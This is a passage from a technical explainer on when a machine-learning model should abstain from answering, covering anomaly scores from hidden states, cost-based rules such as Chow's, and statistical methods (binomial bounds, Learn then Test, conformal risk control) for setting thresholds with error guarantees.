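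Distances and linear probes take little extra computation when the model already computes the hidden states. A prompt embedding probe loses part of this advantage because it inserts vectors at the start of the input, which change everything the model computes afterwards. Unless the operator is willing to let them alter the answer, the score needs a separate pass through the model. An observer also needs its own pass, but one observer can check answers from several suppliers, and replacing a supplier doesn't by itself require a new probe. Replacing the observer does require one, which Rathmayr and colleagues say takes under an hour of computing per model, plus a search for the right layer if the new observer has an unfamiliar design.

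## Does an unusual hidden state mean that the output is wrong?

An unusual hidden state makes an error more likely, but it doesn't mean that the output is wrong. A distance score measures how unfamiliar an input is, while the decision to abstain should depend on how likely the output is to be wrong. If a rule uses the distance score as though it were the probability of an error, it will withhold some correct outputs because the input is unfamiliar and miss some errors on familiar inputs.

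### Four cases

An input can be familiar or unfamiliar, and the output can be right or wrong. Take a classifier that has learned from photographs to tell cats from dogs:

- Familiar and right: a clear photograph of a cat, which the model labels "cat".
- Familiar and wrong: a photograph of a dog that looks rather like a cat, which the model labels "cat".
- Unfamiliar and right: a pencil sketch of a cat, which the model labels "cat".
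- Unfamiliar and wrong: a photograph of an aeroplane, which the model labels "dog".

The sketch is an example of covariate shift, in which the inputs look different but the old labels still apply, so the model may well be right. The aeroplane is an example of semantic shift, in which the input belongs to a class that the model has no label for, so every possible output is wrong. This is the only situation in which an unfamiliar input guarantees an error.

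Suppose that a system receives 900 familiar inputs and gets 5% of them wrong, and 100 unfamiliar inputs and gets 40% of them wrong.

| Inputs | Right outputs | Wrong outputs | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 familiar | 855 | 45 | 5% |
| 100 unfamiliar | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| All 1,000 | 915 | 85 | 8.5% |

A perfect anomaly detector would withhold the outputs for exactly the 100 unfamiliar inputs. This would remove 40 of the 85 errors, discard 60 correct outputs and lower the selective risk from 8.5% to 5%. Withholding 100 outputs at random would leave the risk at about 8.5%, so the detector does help. But a perfect error detector would withhold only the 85 wrong outputs and leave no errors.

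No anomaly detector of this kind can reduce the risk below 5%, because that is the error rate on the familiar inputs. The error rate on the unfamiliar inputs determines only whether the detector is worth using. If the model also got 5% of those wrong, the detector would discard 95 correct outputs and the risk would stay at 5%.

The detector's AUROC is 1 for telling unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones but only 0.70 for telling wrong outputs from right ones.

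Errors on familiar inputs also have more than one cause. *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous inputs, which lie where the classes overlap, from model limitations, such as a straight boundary between classes that only a curve can separate. It also considers data shift, which produces errors on unfamiliar inputs. In one example, an image classifier assigns 0.94 confidence to the wrong label for a garment unlike almost anything in its training data. The paper recommends abstaining on ambiguous inputs, collecting more data after a shift, and replacing a model that is too simple. A single risk score can be high for any of these reasons, so the operator can't tell from the score alone which remedy to use.

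### The optimal rule when some inputs are unfamiliar

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, work out how to combine the chance of an ordinary error with the evidence that an input is unfamiliar. They assign a cost to each of these events:

- The system delivers a wrong output on a familiar input. This costs 1 − c_in − c_out.
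- The system withholds its output on a familiar input. This costs c_in.
- The system delivers any output on an unfamiliar input. This costs c_out.

The rule with the lowest expected cost is to abstain if

(1 − c_in − c_out) × [1 − max over y of P_in(y | x)] + c_out × P_out(x) / P_in(x) > c_in

P_in(y | x) is the probability that a familiar input x belongs to class y, so the expression in square brackets is the chance of an error if the system names the most likely class. P_in(x) and P_out(x) are densities. They measure how common inputs like x are among familiar and unfamiliar inputs, respectively. The ratio P_out(x)/P_in(x) is large when x looks much more like an unfamiliar input than a familiar one. If x could never occur among familiar inputs, the rule always abstains.

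For inputs like x, the expected loss from delivering the output is (1 − c_in − c_out) × P_in(x) × the chance of an error, plus c_out × P_out(x). The expected loss from withholding it is c_in × P_in(x). The system should abstain when delivering has the higher expected loss, and dividing both sides of that inequality by P_in(x) gives the rule.

Here is how it works with c_in = 0.1 and c_out = 0.2, so that the weight on an ordinary error is 0.7:

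| Input | Chance of error | Density ratio | Left side of the rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and familiar | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.014 + 0.020 = 0.034 | Deliver |
| Ambiguous but familiar | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.210 + 0.002 = 0.212 | Abstain |
| Seemingly clear but unfamiliar | 0.02 | 3 | 0.014 + 0.600 = 0.614 | Abstain |
| Slightly ambiguous and slightly unfamiliar | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.070 + 0.060 = 0.130 | Abstain |

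In the last row, neither term exceeds 0.1, but their sum does. With a separate threshold of 0.1 on each term, the system would have delivered this output.

Two older rules are special cases. If c_out is zero, the density ratio drops out and the result is Chow's rule, which abstains when the chance of an error exceeds c_in / (1 − c_in). If c_in and c_out add up to 1, the rule uses only the density ratio, like a pure anomaly detector.

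Narasimhan and colleagues prove that the model's confidence can fail badly as a measure of both terms, because a classifier divides all of the probability among the classes it knows and so can be confident about a strange input. Suppose that a picture has a 19% chance of being a cat, a 1% chance of being a dog and an 80% chance of being a fox, and that the classifier has never seen a fox. It rescales the first two numbers to add up to 1, and so gives "cat" a probability of 0.19 / 0.20 = 95%. This output would pass a threshold on confidence, although it is probably wrong.

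### Estimating the density ratio

Nobody can calculate the optimal rule exactly, because it depends on P_out, the distribution of unanticipated inputs. A Mahalanobis distance avoids this problem because it is computed from familiar inputs alone. If the familiar vectors are Gaussian and the unfamiliar ones are spread evenly over the whole space, the ratio of unfamiliar to familiar density rises with the distance, so the distance ranks inputs correctly, but it may not if either assumption fails.

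Narasimhan and colleagues put existing scores into the formula instead. They measured confidence by the highest class probability. For unfamiliarity, they tried the norm, which is the sum of the absolute values in the hidden state, and the residual, which is the size of the part of the hidden state outside the directions that ordinary data mostly occupy. They proved that the extra loss compared with the optimal rule is limited by the errors in the confidence and unfamiliarity estimates.

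The experiments mixed ordinary images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with equal numbers of unfamiliar images from eight other datasets. They measured the area under a risk-coverage curve, counting every delivered output on an unfamiliar image as a loss. The combined rule with the residual beat confidence alone on five of the eight datasets and did worse on the other three. The largest improvement was on photographs of faces, where the area fell from 0.241 to 0.145. The combined rule with the norm did worse than confidence alone on all eight.

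The norm did much better with a smaller network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. For example, it lowered the area from 0.318 to 0.223 when the unfamiliar images were house numbers. So an operator can't assume that an unfamiliarity score that works well for one model will work well for another, even with the right formula.

Examples of unfamiliar inputs can help to estimate the ratio. Narasimhan and colleagues also trained a version on a "wild" mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images, such as a system might collect after release. When the unfamiliar images in the mixture came from the same dataset as those in the test, this version had the lowest area on five of seven datasets. When they came from a different dataset, the versions trained without unfamiliar images often did better.

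A more basic objection is that the rule applies the penalty c_out to every output the system delivers on an unfamiliar input, even if the output is right. This makes sense for the aeroplane, but not for the sketch of a cat. In the 1,000-input example, the rule would count the 60 correct outputs on unfamiliar inputs as failures if the system delivered them. An operator might still want this. For example, a hospital could decide not to use a classifier on scans from a new type of machine until someone has tested it, however often the classifier is right. But that is a decision about which inputs the hospital has approved, and the written rule should state it separately from the tolerable error rate.

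Kalai and Kanade (2021) explain in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* that nobody can guarantee accuracy on inputs that differ arbitrarily from the training data. Still, a system doesn't have to abstain on all of them. Like El-Yaniv and Wiener's system, Kalai and Kanade's algorithm keeps every candidate rule that fits the training examples, but it chooses where to abstain so that the worst loss under any candidate is as small as possible. It can therefore answer an unfamiliar input on which the candidates agree.

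They prove that the expected loss is at most the penalty for one abstention times the distance between the training and test distributions, plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. If the training data cover exactly the familiar 90% of the test inputs, this distance is 0.1. The limit is then about the expected penalty for abstaining on all of the unfamiliar 10% and nothing else, even though the algorithm doesn't know which inputs those are. The guarantee for classifiers requires error-free training labels, a true rule from a known family, and a batch of unlabelled test inputs to examine beforehand. Few deployed neural networks meet these conditions.

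### Comparing right outputs with wrong ones

*Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) compares how often inputs like x occur among the model's correct predictions, p_c(x), with how often they occur among its wrong predictions, p_w(x), instead of distinguishing familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The system delivers its output if the likelihood ratio p_c(x) / p_w(x) is above a threshold.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about choosing between two hypotheses, implies that a threshold on this likelihood ratio withholds the largest share of wrong outputs among all rules that withhold the same share of correct ones. Any score that ranks inputs in the same order works equally well. The probability that the output is right is one such score, because the odds of being right equal the likelihood ratio times the model's overall odds of being right.

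In the 1,000-input example, the odds of being right are 855 to 45, or 19 to 1, for familiar inputs and 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, for unfamiliar ones. If the only information available is whether an input is familiar, the best strategy is to withhold the unfamiliar inputs first. Getting the error rate on answered inputs below 5% requires information that distinguishes between familiar inputs.

Hidden states may contain that information, but an ordinary distance score doesn't look for it. Heng and Soh therefore compute each distance twice, once to the training examples that the model classified correctly and once to those it got wrong. They apply this to both the Mahalanobis distance and the nearest-neighbour distance. For nearest neighbours, the risk score is

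r(z) = log(distance to correct examples) − log(distance to wrong examples)

where they average the log distance over the nearest few dozen examples of each kind. A vector at a distance of 2 from the correct examples and 4 from the wrong ones gets log(2/4), or about −0.69. Unfortunately, so does a vector at distances of 200 and 400, which is nowhere near any example. The score reflects which kind of example is closer, so it can look safe when there is hardly any evidence either way.

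They tested these scores on CLIP, which matches images with text; EVA, an image classifier; and a small language model that classifies Amazon product reviews. The image test sets included ordinary ImageNet photographs and sets with covariate shift, such as sketches and corrupted images. The table gives a normalised area under the risk-coverage curve, where 0 means the score ranks every wrong output ahead of every right one and 1 means it does as well as random ordering.

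| Score | CLIP, average of seven image sets | EVA, average of four image sets | Reviews with covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.387 | 0.264 | 0.401 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.569 | 0.284 | 0.750 |
| Mahalanobis, correct against wrong | 0.276 | 0.180 | 0.422 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.474 | 0.282 | 0.711 |
| Nearest-neighbour, correct against wrong | 0.225 | 0.188 | 0.412 |
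| Gap between the two highest class scores | 0.200 | 0.172 | 0.410 |
| Best combination of a distance and an output score | 0.163 | 0.157 | 0.387 |

The plain distances do worse than the highest class probability in every column. Using right and wrong examples as references makes them much better, especially on reviews, where the plain distances are nearly useless. Only the reference examples changed, while the hidden states and the type of distance stayed the same, so the improvement is strong evidence that detecting unusual hidden states is a different task from detecting wrong outputs.

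But the results are better evidence for the method than for hidden states. The gap between the model's two highest class scores, before it converts them to probabilities, needs no labelled examples and beats both improved distances in every column of the table, though only narrowly on reviews. An improved distance does better on several individual test sets. On ordinary ImageNet photographs with CLIP, for example, the nearest-neighbour version scores 0.230 and the gap 0.246. Adding a distance to an output score improves the result from 0.200 to 0.163 on CLIP, but only from 0.401 to 0.387 on reviews. The best combination varies by column, so someone who had to choose one in advance might do slightly worse.

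Heng and Soh compare CLIP's 0.163 with EVA's 0.157, but these averages cover different test sets. On the four sets used for both models, CLIP's best average is 0.187, so EVA's lead is larger than the first comparison shows.

Combining signals doesn't always help. SIRC, an earlier method that multiplies a confidence score by a factor based on unfamiliarity, averaged 0.819 on CLIP, far worse than the highest class probability alone. SIRC was designed for inputs from new classes, while these tests mostly contain unusual-looking examples of known classes.

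The improved distances also require examples of the model's mistakes. With about one labelled image per class, adding the nearest-neighbour score to the gap made almost no difference on ordinary ImageNet photographs (0.245 against 0.246). With ten times as many labelled images, the result was 0.229, and with the full training set it was 0.187. A model that has memorised its training data makes few mistakes on it, so an operator may have to collect examples of mistakes from other data.

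### Summaries and translations

A generator's outputs vary in quality instead of being simply right or wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of hidden-state distances on two such models. One was trained on BBC stories to summarise news articles, and the other translated English into French.

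They averaged the hidden states over the input tokens and, separately, over the output tokens. For each average, they computed the relative Mahalanobis distance, using general web text as the background. This distance is closely related to the optimal rule. If both Gaussians fit, it equals twice the logarithm of the density ratio plus a constant, with web text standing in for unfamiliar inputs, whose distribution is unknown.

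Perplexity measures how improbable an output is under the model, averaged over the tokens, so low perplexity means that the model was confident. For recognising articles from CNN and the Daily Mail as unfamiliar, the distance on the output reached an AUROC of 0.958. Perplexity reached 0.424, which is worse than guessing, because the model was more confident on these articles than on BBC ones. A common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted".

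The results were different for predicting quality. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between each score and quality, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. The quality measure was human ratings for the summaries and an automatic metric for the translations.

| Score | Summaries, familiar only | Summaries, all | Translations, familiar only | Translations, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
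| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Distance on the input | 0.015 | 0.336 | 0.147 | 0.195 |
| Distance on the output | 0.053 | 0.385 | 0.086 | 0.170 |
| Perplexity and input distance | 0.186 | 0.358 | 0.321 | 0.361 |
| Perplexity and output distance | 0.250 | 0.415 | 0.323 | 0.356 |

Among familiar articles, the distance barely predicts which summaries are good. It becomes useful when the test includes online stories and chat conversations, which the model summarises badly. This is consistent with the 1,000-input example, where the distance mainly separates groups of inputs with different error rates. The 0.385 therefore depends on the mix of datasets, and the relationship would be weaker for a service that receives mostly news articles.

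Perplexity has the opposite weakness, since its correlation with human ratings falls from 0.256 on BBC articles to 0.068 on chat conversations. Combining the scores gives the best results on the mixed data for both tasks, but on familiar summaries the combinations do slightly worse than perplexity alone.

Each combination in the table is a sum of percentile ranks, where a percentile rank is a score's position in a sorted list of all the scores. This method needs no quality labels, but an input's rank depends on what else is in the list. A fixed threshold would therefore also need a fixed reference list.

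One of the translation datasets, a collection of legal texts, shows why failing to detect unfamiliar inputs can be harmless. Ren and colleagues had labelled it as unfamiliar, but the input distance had an AUROC of 0.389, so it tended to rate the legal texts as more familiar than text from the model's training domain. The legal texts shared many words with the training data, and the model translated them well. The distance therefore failed as an anomaly detector on this dataset but correctly favoured delivering the translations.

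### What one score can't separate

Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty (2026) argue in *HalluPrism* that no rule based on a single score can be perfectly reliable unless the score determines whether the output is safe to deliver. Such a rule must make the same decision for every output with the same score, so if some of those outputs are safe and others are unsafe, it will be wrong about at least some of them. This applies whether the score comes from hidden states, confidence or a second model acting as a judge.

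The paper states the condition for a range of scores, which is too loose, because a range can contain both safe and unsafe answers and still have a threshold inside it that separates them perfectly. The argument works only if safe and unsafe answers have the same scores.

The theorem's conclusion depends mostly on its requirement that abstention be perfect. It counts withholding a safe answer as an error, just like delivering an unsafe one. A system that abstains on every score shared by safe and unsafe answers delivers no unsafe answers from that group, though it also withholds the safe ones. An operator who can tolerate a 1% error rate doesn't need a perfect score. So the theorem rules out error-free abstention, but not abstention that is good enough to use.

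Their second argument matters more in practice. Someone chooses a threshold using validation data and then applies it to new inputs. The error rate measured on the validation data carries over only under some assumption that links it to the new inputs, for example that the share of unsafe answers among those above the confidence threshold stays the same. Without such an assumption, the model could be wrong on every new input the rule accepts. This is the worst case, but improving the score cannot rule it out.

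A second signal helps if it separates outputs that the first one leaves mixed. Suppose that the system in the 1,000-input example also has a confidence score, which divides the inputs as follows:

| Inputs | Right outputs | Wrong outputs | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, high confidence | 792 | 8 | 1% |
| Familiar, low confidence | 63 | 37 | 37% |
| Unfamiliar, high confidence | 40 | 10 | 20% |
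| Unfamiliar, low confidence | 20 | 30 | 60% |

Suppose that the operator can withhold 200 outputs. A system that uses only familiarity withholds the outputs for the 100 unfamiliar inputs and 100 others at random, which leaves a risk of 5%. A system that uses only confidence withholds the 150 low-confidence outputs and 50 others at random, which leaves a risk of about 2.1%. A system that uses both delivers only the 800 high-confidence outputs for familiar inputs, and the risk is 1%. The remaining 8 errors have the same familiarity and confidence as 792 correct outputs, so no rule based on these two signals can separate them.

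A system can combine several signals into one score, such as the estimated probability of an error given all the signals, without losing anything relevant to the decision. How well the system decides depends on whether the signals contain the relevant information and whether the formula that combines them preserves it, not on the number of scores.

Prakash and colleagues study models that answer questions about images. They rerun each question with a degraded image, with a blank image and with a changed prompt. The resulting signals come from the model's behaviour, not from its hidden states. They are good for identifying the kind of error, such as an imaginary object or a mistake about left and right, but a signal can do this without improving on confidence as a way to tell whether there is an error.

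Three handmade formulas that lower the confidence when the other signals are high made every model worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. For Qwen3-VL, the AUROC fell from 0.81 with confidence alone to 0.73 with the best formula.

A penalty can reverse a correct ranking. If a right answer has a confidence of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.8, multiplying them by 0.5 and 0.7 gives 0.45 and 0.56, so the wrong answer ranks higher. The blank-image signal made such reversals likely. It averaged between 0.91 and 1 in every setting, so multiplying confidence by one minus the highest signal brought almost every score close to zero. Tiny differences in the signal could then outweigh large differences in confidence. Prakash and colleagues didn't test a formula fitted to labelled examples, which could have given that signal little weight.

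## How is the threshold chosen, and what does it guarantee?

Turning a risk score into a decision requires a threshold τ. An operator can set τ based on how much harm errors and abstentions cause, the scores of ordinary inputs, or the error rate on a calibration set, with or without a margin for chance variation in that set. These methods control different quantities, and some give no guarantee about errors.

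### Weighing the costs

Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow analysed in a 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections, sets the threshold using the penalties for each outcome. Suppose the penalty is 10 for a wrong output, 1 for an abstention and 0 for a correct output. If the probability of an error is p, the average penalty is 10p for delivering the output and 1 for abstaining, so the system should abstain when p is above 0.1.

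Withholding a correct output may do more harm than withholding a wrong one. If the losses are 3 and 1, the expected loss from abstaining is 3(1 − p) + p, and the threshold rises to 0.25.

If the probabilities are accurate, Chow's rule gives the lowest possible average cost. A threshold of 0.1 also keeps the selective risk at or below 10%, because no delivered output has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. But if outputs with a score of 0.05 are actually wrong 20% of the time, the system will still deliver them at an average cost of 2 each, twice the cost of abstaining. Applying the rule won't reveal the mistake.

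It can also be hard to quantify the harm of abstaining or making an error. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. It isn't clear what number to put on an unnecessary handover or a crash.

### A cost rule with hidden states

Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, apply a cost rule to probabilities that they read from a language model's hidden states. In the simplest version, they average the hidden states over the output's tokens at one layer. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, then uses this average and the model's own probability for the output to estimate the chance that the output is correct. The system delivers the output if the estimate is above

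(U_withhold wrong − U_deliver wrong) / [(U_withhold wrong − U_deliver wrong) + (U_deliver correct − U_withhold correct)]

where each U is the utility of one outcome. With costs of 10, 1 and 0, this is (−1 + 10) / [(−1 + 10) + (0 + 1)] = 0.9. Requiring a 90% chance of being correct is the same as abstaining above a 10% chance of error, so the formula agrees with Chow's rule.

They score decision quality from 0, for a system that always chooses wrong, to 1, for one that always chooses right. The table gives the average over all thresholds and six models. "Recalibrated" means they adjusted the model's probability to match the observed accuracy.

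| Task | Model's own probability | Recalibrated probability | Hidden states, late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Calls to software tools | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Summaries of scientific papers | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

These scores are less impressive than they look, because a score of 0 is easy to beat. If a model is right half the time, an estimator that always answers "50%" gets 0.75. Subramani and colleagues also report results for the best layer in each third of the network, which may slightly overstate how well hidden states work, though a version that combined all the layers did about as well.

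Still, the hidden states clearly help with tool calls. For one model, using them with 25 labelled examples worked better than recalibrating its probabilities on 1,000. The hidden states add almost nothing on summaries.

The tool-call results also show why calibration isn't enough. The recalibrated probabilities had a lower calibration error than the hidden-state estimates (0.02 against 0.07, a difference that wasn't statistically significant), but led to worse decisions. They stayed close to the average accuracy, which made them roughly right overall but of little use for telling good calls from bad ones. The hidden-state estimates don't give the operator a guarantee about the error rate either, and their calibration error of 0.07 is large when the threshold is 0.1.

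### Fixing the false-alarm rate

An operator who has no examples of errors can still limit the false-alarm rate. Suppose the limit is 5% and the operator has risk scores for 99 ordinary inputs. The threshold is then the 95th smallest score. A new ordinary input is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and it exceeds the threshold only if it lands in the top five. The chance of a false alarm is therefore 5%, however well or badly the score predicts errors.

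*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) sorts the n scores from smallest to largest and sets the threshold at the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the limit. With a 5% limit and fewer than 19 scores, that position doesn't exist, so the system can't raise any alarms.

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, so the rate for any one set can be higher. For example, with 1,000 examples and a limit of 10%, the true rate is typically between 8% and 12%.

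This does not guarantee that the threshold will catch many errors. A random score would also have a 5% false-alarm rate, and it would catch only 5% of the wrong outputs. *A Gentle Introduction* applies the method to a detector of toxic comments, which caught 70% of them with the false-alarm limit set at 10%. The method guarantees the 10% limit, but the share of toxic comments caught depends on the detector and the comments. An operator with labelled outputs can set the threshold using the scores of correct outputs instead of ordinary inputs. This limits the share of correct outputs wrongly flagged, but the share of errors caught is still unknown.

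### Meeting a target on the calibration set

Operators usually care most about the error rate among delivered outputs. The obvious approach is to try every threshold on the calibration set and choose the loosest one that meets the target error rate.

A threshold can meet the target on the calibration data by luck. Suppose the target is 5% and a threshold's true error rate is 6%. If 500 calibration outputs pass the threshold, the chance of seeing 25 errors or fewer, and so meeting the target, is about 20%. Choosing the loosest threshold that meets the target makes this worse, because it favours thresholds whose calibration error was low by chance.

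The ten outputs in the first table are an extreme case. With a target error rate of 15%, an operator would deliver seven of them, one of which is wrong. But one error in seven is compatible with a true error rate as high as 52%, at 95% confidence.

### Adding a statistical bound

The remedy is to calculate the highest error rate that is still compatible with the data. Suppose that the threshold was fixed beforehand and that it delivers m calibration outputs, k of them wrong. The upper bound b is the error rate at which there would be only a δ chance of seeing k errors or fewer:

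Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(m, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)^(m − j) = δ

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j outputs from m. With no errors, this simplifies to (1 − b)^m = δ. For δ = 5%:

- 0 errors in 300 delivered outputs gives a bound of about 1%
- 5 errors in 500 gives a bound of about 2.1%

The first result makes sense because if the true error rate were 1%, the chance of 300 correct outputs in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. When there are no errors, 3/m closely approximates the 95% bound.

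"95% confidence" describes the procedure. If many operators each drew their own calibration set and calculated the bound, it would be below the true error rate for at most 5% of them. An individual operator can't tell whether their own bound is too low.

Low limits require a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, an operator needs at least 299 delivered outputs with no errors. The same bound applies to false alarms. Gao's 23 harmless examples were too few to support a 10% limit, because even with no false alarms among them, the 95% bound is about 12%.

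### Searching for a threshold, step by step

The bound above is valid for one threshold fixed beforehand. An operator who tries many thresholds may pick one that did well by chance, so the bound has to be corrected. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds tried. For 0 errors in 300, trying 10 thresholds raises the bound from 1% to 1.75%, and trying 1,000 raises it to 3.2%.

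Geifman and El-Yaniv keep the number of thresholds small by using a binary search:

1. Sort the m calibration examples by risk score.
2. Set the threshold in the middle, so that the system delivers the safer half.
3. Count the errors among the delivered outputs and calculate the upper bound, using δ divided by log₂ m (rounded up).
4. If the bound is below the target, try a looser threshold, halfway towards the loosest one still possible. If not, try a stricter one in the same way.
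5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the search has tried log₂ m thresholds.

Suppose there are 1,000 calibration examples, the target is 5%, and δ = 5%. The search tries 10 thresholds, so each bound uses δ/10 = 0.5%.

| Outputs delivered | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 2.0% | 4.2% | Loosen |
| 750 | 30 | 4.0% | 6.2% | Tighten |
| 625 | 17 | 2.7% | 4.9% | Loosen |
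| 687 | 23 | 3.3% | 5.5% | Tighten |

Six more steps narrow down the threshold within the range of 625 to 687 delivered outputs. An operator who looked only at the observed error rate would have accepted the threshold that delivers 750. The correction also rules out the threshold that delivers 687, which would have passed with a bound of 4.7% if the operator had fixed it beforehand.

The algorithm returns the last threshold it tried, even if that threshold did not pass, so the operator has to compare the final bound with the target. The proof also assumes that each threshold was fixed in advance, but the search chooses each one based on the earlier error counts.

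Geifman and El-Yaniv used the highest class probability as the score and set a strict δ of 0.1%. They then measured the error rate on images not used in the search, and the results were reassuring.

| Images and network | Target | Coverage | Error rate on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 2% | 21.3% | 1.9% |
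| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 10% | 59.5% | 9.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2% | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 10% | 65.0% | 9.9% |

Every reported error rate, including those not in the table, stayed below its bound. The loss of coverage depends mostly on how good the classifier is. A 2% error limit requires withholding relatively few outputs on CIFAR-10, but about three quarters of them on ImageNet.

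### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. For each threshold on a list fixed in advance, the method tests the hypothesis that the true error rate is above the limit, and certifies the threshold if that hypothesis is rejected. The operator can apply the Bonferroni correction to the whole list and then choose any certified threshold, such as the one with the highest coverage.

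When the list of thresholds is long, it is better to test them in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, and stop at the first one that fails. Each test can then use the full δ, because the procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

The order in which thresholds are tested has to be fixed without looking at the calibration data. It also shouldn't start with too strict a threshold, because one that delivers only 20 outputs fails a test for a 10% error limit even if all 20 are correct, and the procedure would stop there. In an experiment on ImageNet, Angelopoulos and colleagues ignored thresholds that delivered fewer than 25 outputs.

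The method can also set two thresholds at once. In one test on CIFAR-10, the system rejected images that looked unfamiliar and gave a set of possible labels for the rest. The limits were 5% of ordinary images rejected and 1% of label sets missing the right label. With δ = 10%, the version with the most elaborate testing order broke at least one limit in 10% of trials, as intended. The system also rejected more than 99% of ImageNet images, though the guarantee doesn't cover that rate.

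### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control limits the average loss instead of giving a bound that holds with 95% confidence. For a loss between 0 and 1, the operator chooses the loosest threshold at which the average loss on n calibration examples is at most

α − (1 − α) / n

With α = 10% and 1,000 examples, the average loss has to be at most 9.91%. A 95% bound requires a much larger margin. With 1,000 delivered outputs and a threshold fixed beforehand, the bound is below 10% only if the observed error rate is 8.4% or less.

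The guarantee is weaker in return. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that it holds on average over both the new inputs and the possible calibration sets. One operator's threshold can therefore have a true loss above α, as long as other operators' losses are low enough to keep the average at or below α. This is a poor fit for an organisation that will calibrate once and use the same threshold for a year.

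Another condition is that the loss never rises when the threshold gets stricter. Selective risk doesn't meet this condition, because withholding a correct output can raise the risk, as in the table of ten outputs. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that without this condition, the average loss can exceed the limit by as much as the range of the loss allows.

An operator can avoid the problem by assigning a loss of 1 to each wrong output the system delivers and 0 to everything else, including abstentions. Making the rule stricter never increases this loss. But the guarantee then covers the share of all inputs that receive a wrong output, which Traub and colleagues recommend for evaluation. If the limit is 5% and the system answers half of its inputs, up to 10% of its answers can be wrong.

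*Conformal Risk Control* also suggests replacing the loss at each threshold with the largest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but withholds too many answers unless the original loss almost never rose as the threshold got stricter. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with applying the same change to the average loss, which gives a lower curve but doesn't adjust for small samples. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two steps. A loss that never rises makes the choice of threshold stable, and that stability controls the risk. A guarantee is therefore still possible for other losses if leaving out one calibration example hardly changes the result.

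For a limit on selective risk, the binomial bound with Learn then Test's fixed order is the simplest choice with a sound guarantee.

### What the calibration data must be like

All of these guarantees assume that the calibration and deployment examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the combined examples is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this assumption. It can fail as soon as the model is released, or later if the inputs change, and the guarantees may then no longer hold.

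The bound on the error rate can be too low if an engineer trains the probe or chooses its layer on the calibration set, because the scores will separate right outputs from wrong ones better there than on new inputs. Counting related outputs as independent can cause the same problem. Five hundred answers from 50 conversations contain less information than 500 from separate conversations, so the bound of 2.1% for 5 errors in 500 would be too low.

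The guarantee also depends on the labels, because the bound applies to errors as the labels define them. Salem and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on science questions by flipping calibration labels at random. Coverage fell from 84.9% to 56.6% when they flipped 5% of the labels, and to 8.5% when they flipped 10%. Most answers were correct, so most flips marked correct answers as wrong, which made the rule stricter. Random labeling mistakes therefore reduce coverage but are fairly safe. A grader that tends to accept wrong answers would make the rule too lenient, and the true error rate could be well above the bound.

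### Averages and groups

A limit on the overall error rate doesn't protect each group of inputs. In the earlier example with 1,000 inputs, the system could deliver everything and still meet a 10% limit, although the model is wrong on 40% of the unfamiliar inputs. An operator who wants the limit to hold for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs has to calibrate a threshold for each group, which requires enough labelled examples from each. (Which people end up with fewer answers is a separate problem.)

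Salem and colleagues propose a method for groups arranged in a tree, with all inputs at the top, subjects below, and levels of difficulty within each subject:

1. Leave out any group with fewer than 30 calibration examples.
2. Divide δ by the number of groups that remain.
3. Starting with the most specific groups, find the loosest of 100 thresholds at which the binomial bound is within the limit. If there isn't one, the group has no threshold.
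4. Calibrate each broader group only on the examples that the more specific groups didn't answer, because those are the ones it will receive in use.
5. For a new input, try the threshold of the most specific group first, then those of the broader groups. Abstain if the input passes none of them.

The main test used 1,172 multiple-choice science questions, half of them for calibration, with a 10% limit on the error rate and δ = 5%. The score was based on the model's probability for its chosen answer. The last column gives the share of 500 random splits in which the error rate on the other half exceeded 10%.

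| Model and method | Coverage | Error rate | Splits over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, one threshold | 84.9% | 7.0% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, hierarchical | 47.8% | 1.8% | 0% |
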